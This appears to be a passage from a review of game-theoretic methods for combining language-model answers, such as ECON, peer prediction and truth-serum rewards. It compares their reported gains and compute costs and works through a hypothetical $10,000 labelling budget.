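The comparison with a vote is less fair than it looks. On MATH, each of the 64 answers used about 186 tokens, so ECON's token budget would have covered a vote among about nine. A vote of that size is the relevant baseline, and a small vote often achieves most of the gain of a large one. The vote was also a weak baseline, trailing ECON by 10.9% across five reasoning benchmarks, while a single answer from a prompt with worked examples trailed by only 6.3%. The 11.2% gain that Xie and colleagues claim over other multi-model methods is, in their detailed results, the margin over Tree of Thoughts, which searches among partial solutions. The margin over rStar, which they class as a multi-model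 method, was 6.4%.

Much of the gain also comes from the coordinator's hint. When the coordinator gave no strategy, accuracy on MATH fell from 81.5% to 71.4%, only 4 points above the 64-answer vote. The payoff mattered too, since training on random rewards gave 62.7%.

ECON also did better than debate on a harder task, planning trips within a budget and other constraints. With GPT-4-Turbo and all the travel information provided in advance, 15.2% of ECON's plans met every requirement, compared with 7.1% for debate and 4.4% for the model alone.

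Xie and colleagues also prove that ECON's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while debate's grows linearly. The proof for debate assumes a zero-sum game in which players must keep randomising. The discussion in their experiments has no winner, so the proof does not explain why it scored lower.

### What the games cost

The cost of a game comes from the model calls that produce the reports and the arithmetic that turns them into payoffs or an equilibrium.

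| Method | Model calls | Solving the game |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium ranking (the Consensus Game) | About 12 scorings per four-option question | 5,000 updates, about 0.2 seconds |
| VERDICT | 9 scorings per reasoning step | A system of three equations per candidate |
| Peer Elicitation Games | 3 verdicts per answer | 10 rounds of updates per batch of 8 tasks |
| Pairwise peer prediction | Players² × experts scorings per question | Adding up the scores |
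| Truth serum as a training reward | 64 responses per question in each training step | A few logarithms per response |
| ECON | 1 strategy, 3 answers and 1 merged answer per question | Training small networks in advance |

The arithmetic in most of these methods takes very little compute. Jacob and colleagues measured about 40 microseconds per update with unoptimised code. But their game needs each candidate's probability under two generator prompts and one discriminator prompt, about three times as many scorings as the usual ranking. In the method by Sinha and colleagues, the nine scoring calls use most of the compute, and averaging the judges' scores would need the same nine. The game by Chen and colleagues uses the same three verdicts as a plain vote would. Any reliable gain over averaging or voting on the same scores or verdicts is therefore worth having.

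In pairwise peer prediction, each expert must score every answer against every other, so the number of scorings grows quickly as players are added. Two players and one expert need 4 scorings per question, and four players and three experts need 48. The second theorem of Qiu and colleagues calls for 7,500 players and 7,500 experts, which would take about 420 billion. Their experiment was much smaller, and took 20 to 80 GPU hours to evaluate two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions with one 7-billion-parameter expert. That is 10 to 40 GPU hours per model, compared with 10 to 30 for a model judge of the same size as the expert, so at this scale peer prediction uses only slightly more compute.

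Mytsyk and colleagues report that training with the serum as the reward took 9.37 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about 85 times as many as the 0.11 × 10¹⁷ for fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers. Most of that computation comes from reinforcement learning itself, since the same training with correct answers as the reward took 6.85 × 10¹⁷ operations. Peer Truth Serum, which doesn't require forecasts, used 17% fewer training tokens than the full serum. Sampling sixteen responses per question should cut the computation to about a quarter and roughly double the noise in the group's averages, but nobody has tested whether the training would still work.

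Even with the factor of 85, computing costs little for a 3-billion-parameter model. If a graphics processor sustains 3 × 10¹³ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both assumptions), the serum run costs about $17. Having a person label the 800 training questions at an assumed $5 each would cost $4,000. The advantage would shrink for a larger model, because the computing cost grows with model size and the price of a label does not.

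### Four ways to spend $10,000

Suppose a team has to label 100,000 answers "correct" or "incorrect" and can spend $10,000, or 10 cents per answer. Every price and accuracy here is an assumption:

- A verdict from a small model costs 1 cent and is right 70% of the time. With a forecast of the other verdicts, it costs 2 cents.
- A verdict from a strong model costs 10 cents and is right 85% of the time.
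- A human check costs $5 and is always right.

The small models' errors are either independent or shared. In the shared case, a fifth of the answers mislead them all, as in the earlier example of a vote with correlated errors. The table gives the percentage of labels that are correct.

| Purchase for each answer | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One strong verdict | 85.0 | 85.0 |
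| Vote among nine small verdicts | 90.1 | 79.6 |
| Vote among five small verdicts with forecasts | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The last row is the starting point for a game such as the truth serum. To be the best purchase, the game must add 6.4 points if errors are independent and 7.0 points if they are shared. With shared errors, it would have to correct about a third of the misleading answers. The truth serum lost a point on the code-review items, and VERDICT's equilibrium gained 1.45 points over averaging. Peer Elicitation Games gained 4 points over their best single discriminator on ARC-Challenge.

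A game that rewards only verdicts, such as one with the determinant payment, could use all nine small-model verdicts. It would then have to add only 5.4 points of accuracy in the shared case to match the strong model. More votes would not close that gap, because the vote can't exceed 80% accuracy in that case.

Human checks are more useful for choosing a labeller than for producing the labels, since $10,000 pays for only 2,000 checks, enough for 2% of the answers. The team could spend $1,000 on 200 checks and compare the nine-way vote with the strong model on those answers. This would identify the better labeller more than 90% of the time in either case. If the vote does better, the remaining $9,000 pays for running it on every answer. If the strong model does better, the money covers about 89,000 verdicts from it and one small-model verdict on each of the other answers, for an accuracy of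 83.3%.

If the two cases are equally likely, checking first gives about 86.4% on average, allowing for wrong choices, compared with 85.0% for always using the strong model and 84.8% for always voting. The checks cost the same however many answers there are, so they are more worthwhile on larger jobs. For 10,000 answers at the same 10 cents each, they would use up the whole budget. The calculation also assumes that the people checking make no mistakes, which the audit of physics benchmarks gives reason to doubt.

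The 200 checks would be too few to show whether a game is a point or two more accurate than a vote. If the two differ in correctness on 5% of answers, detecting a gain of 1.5 points takes nearly 900 checked answers. At $5 each, the checks would cost about $4,400, almost half the budget.
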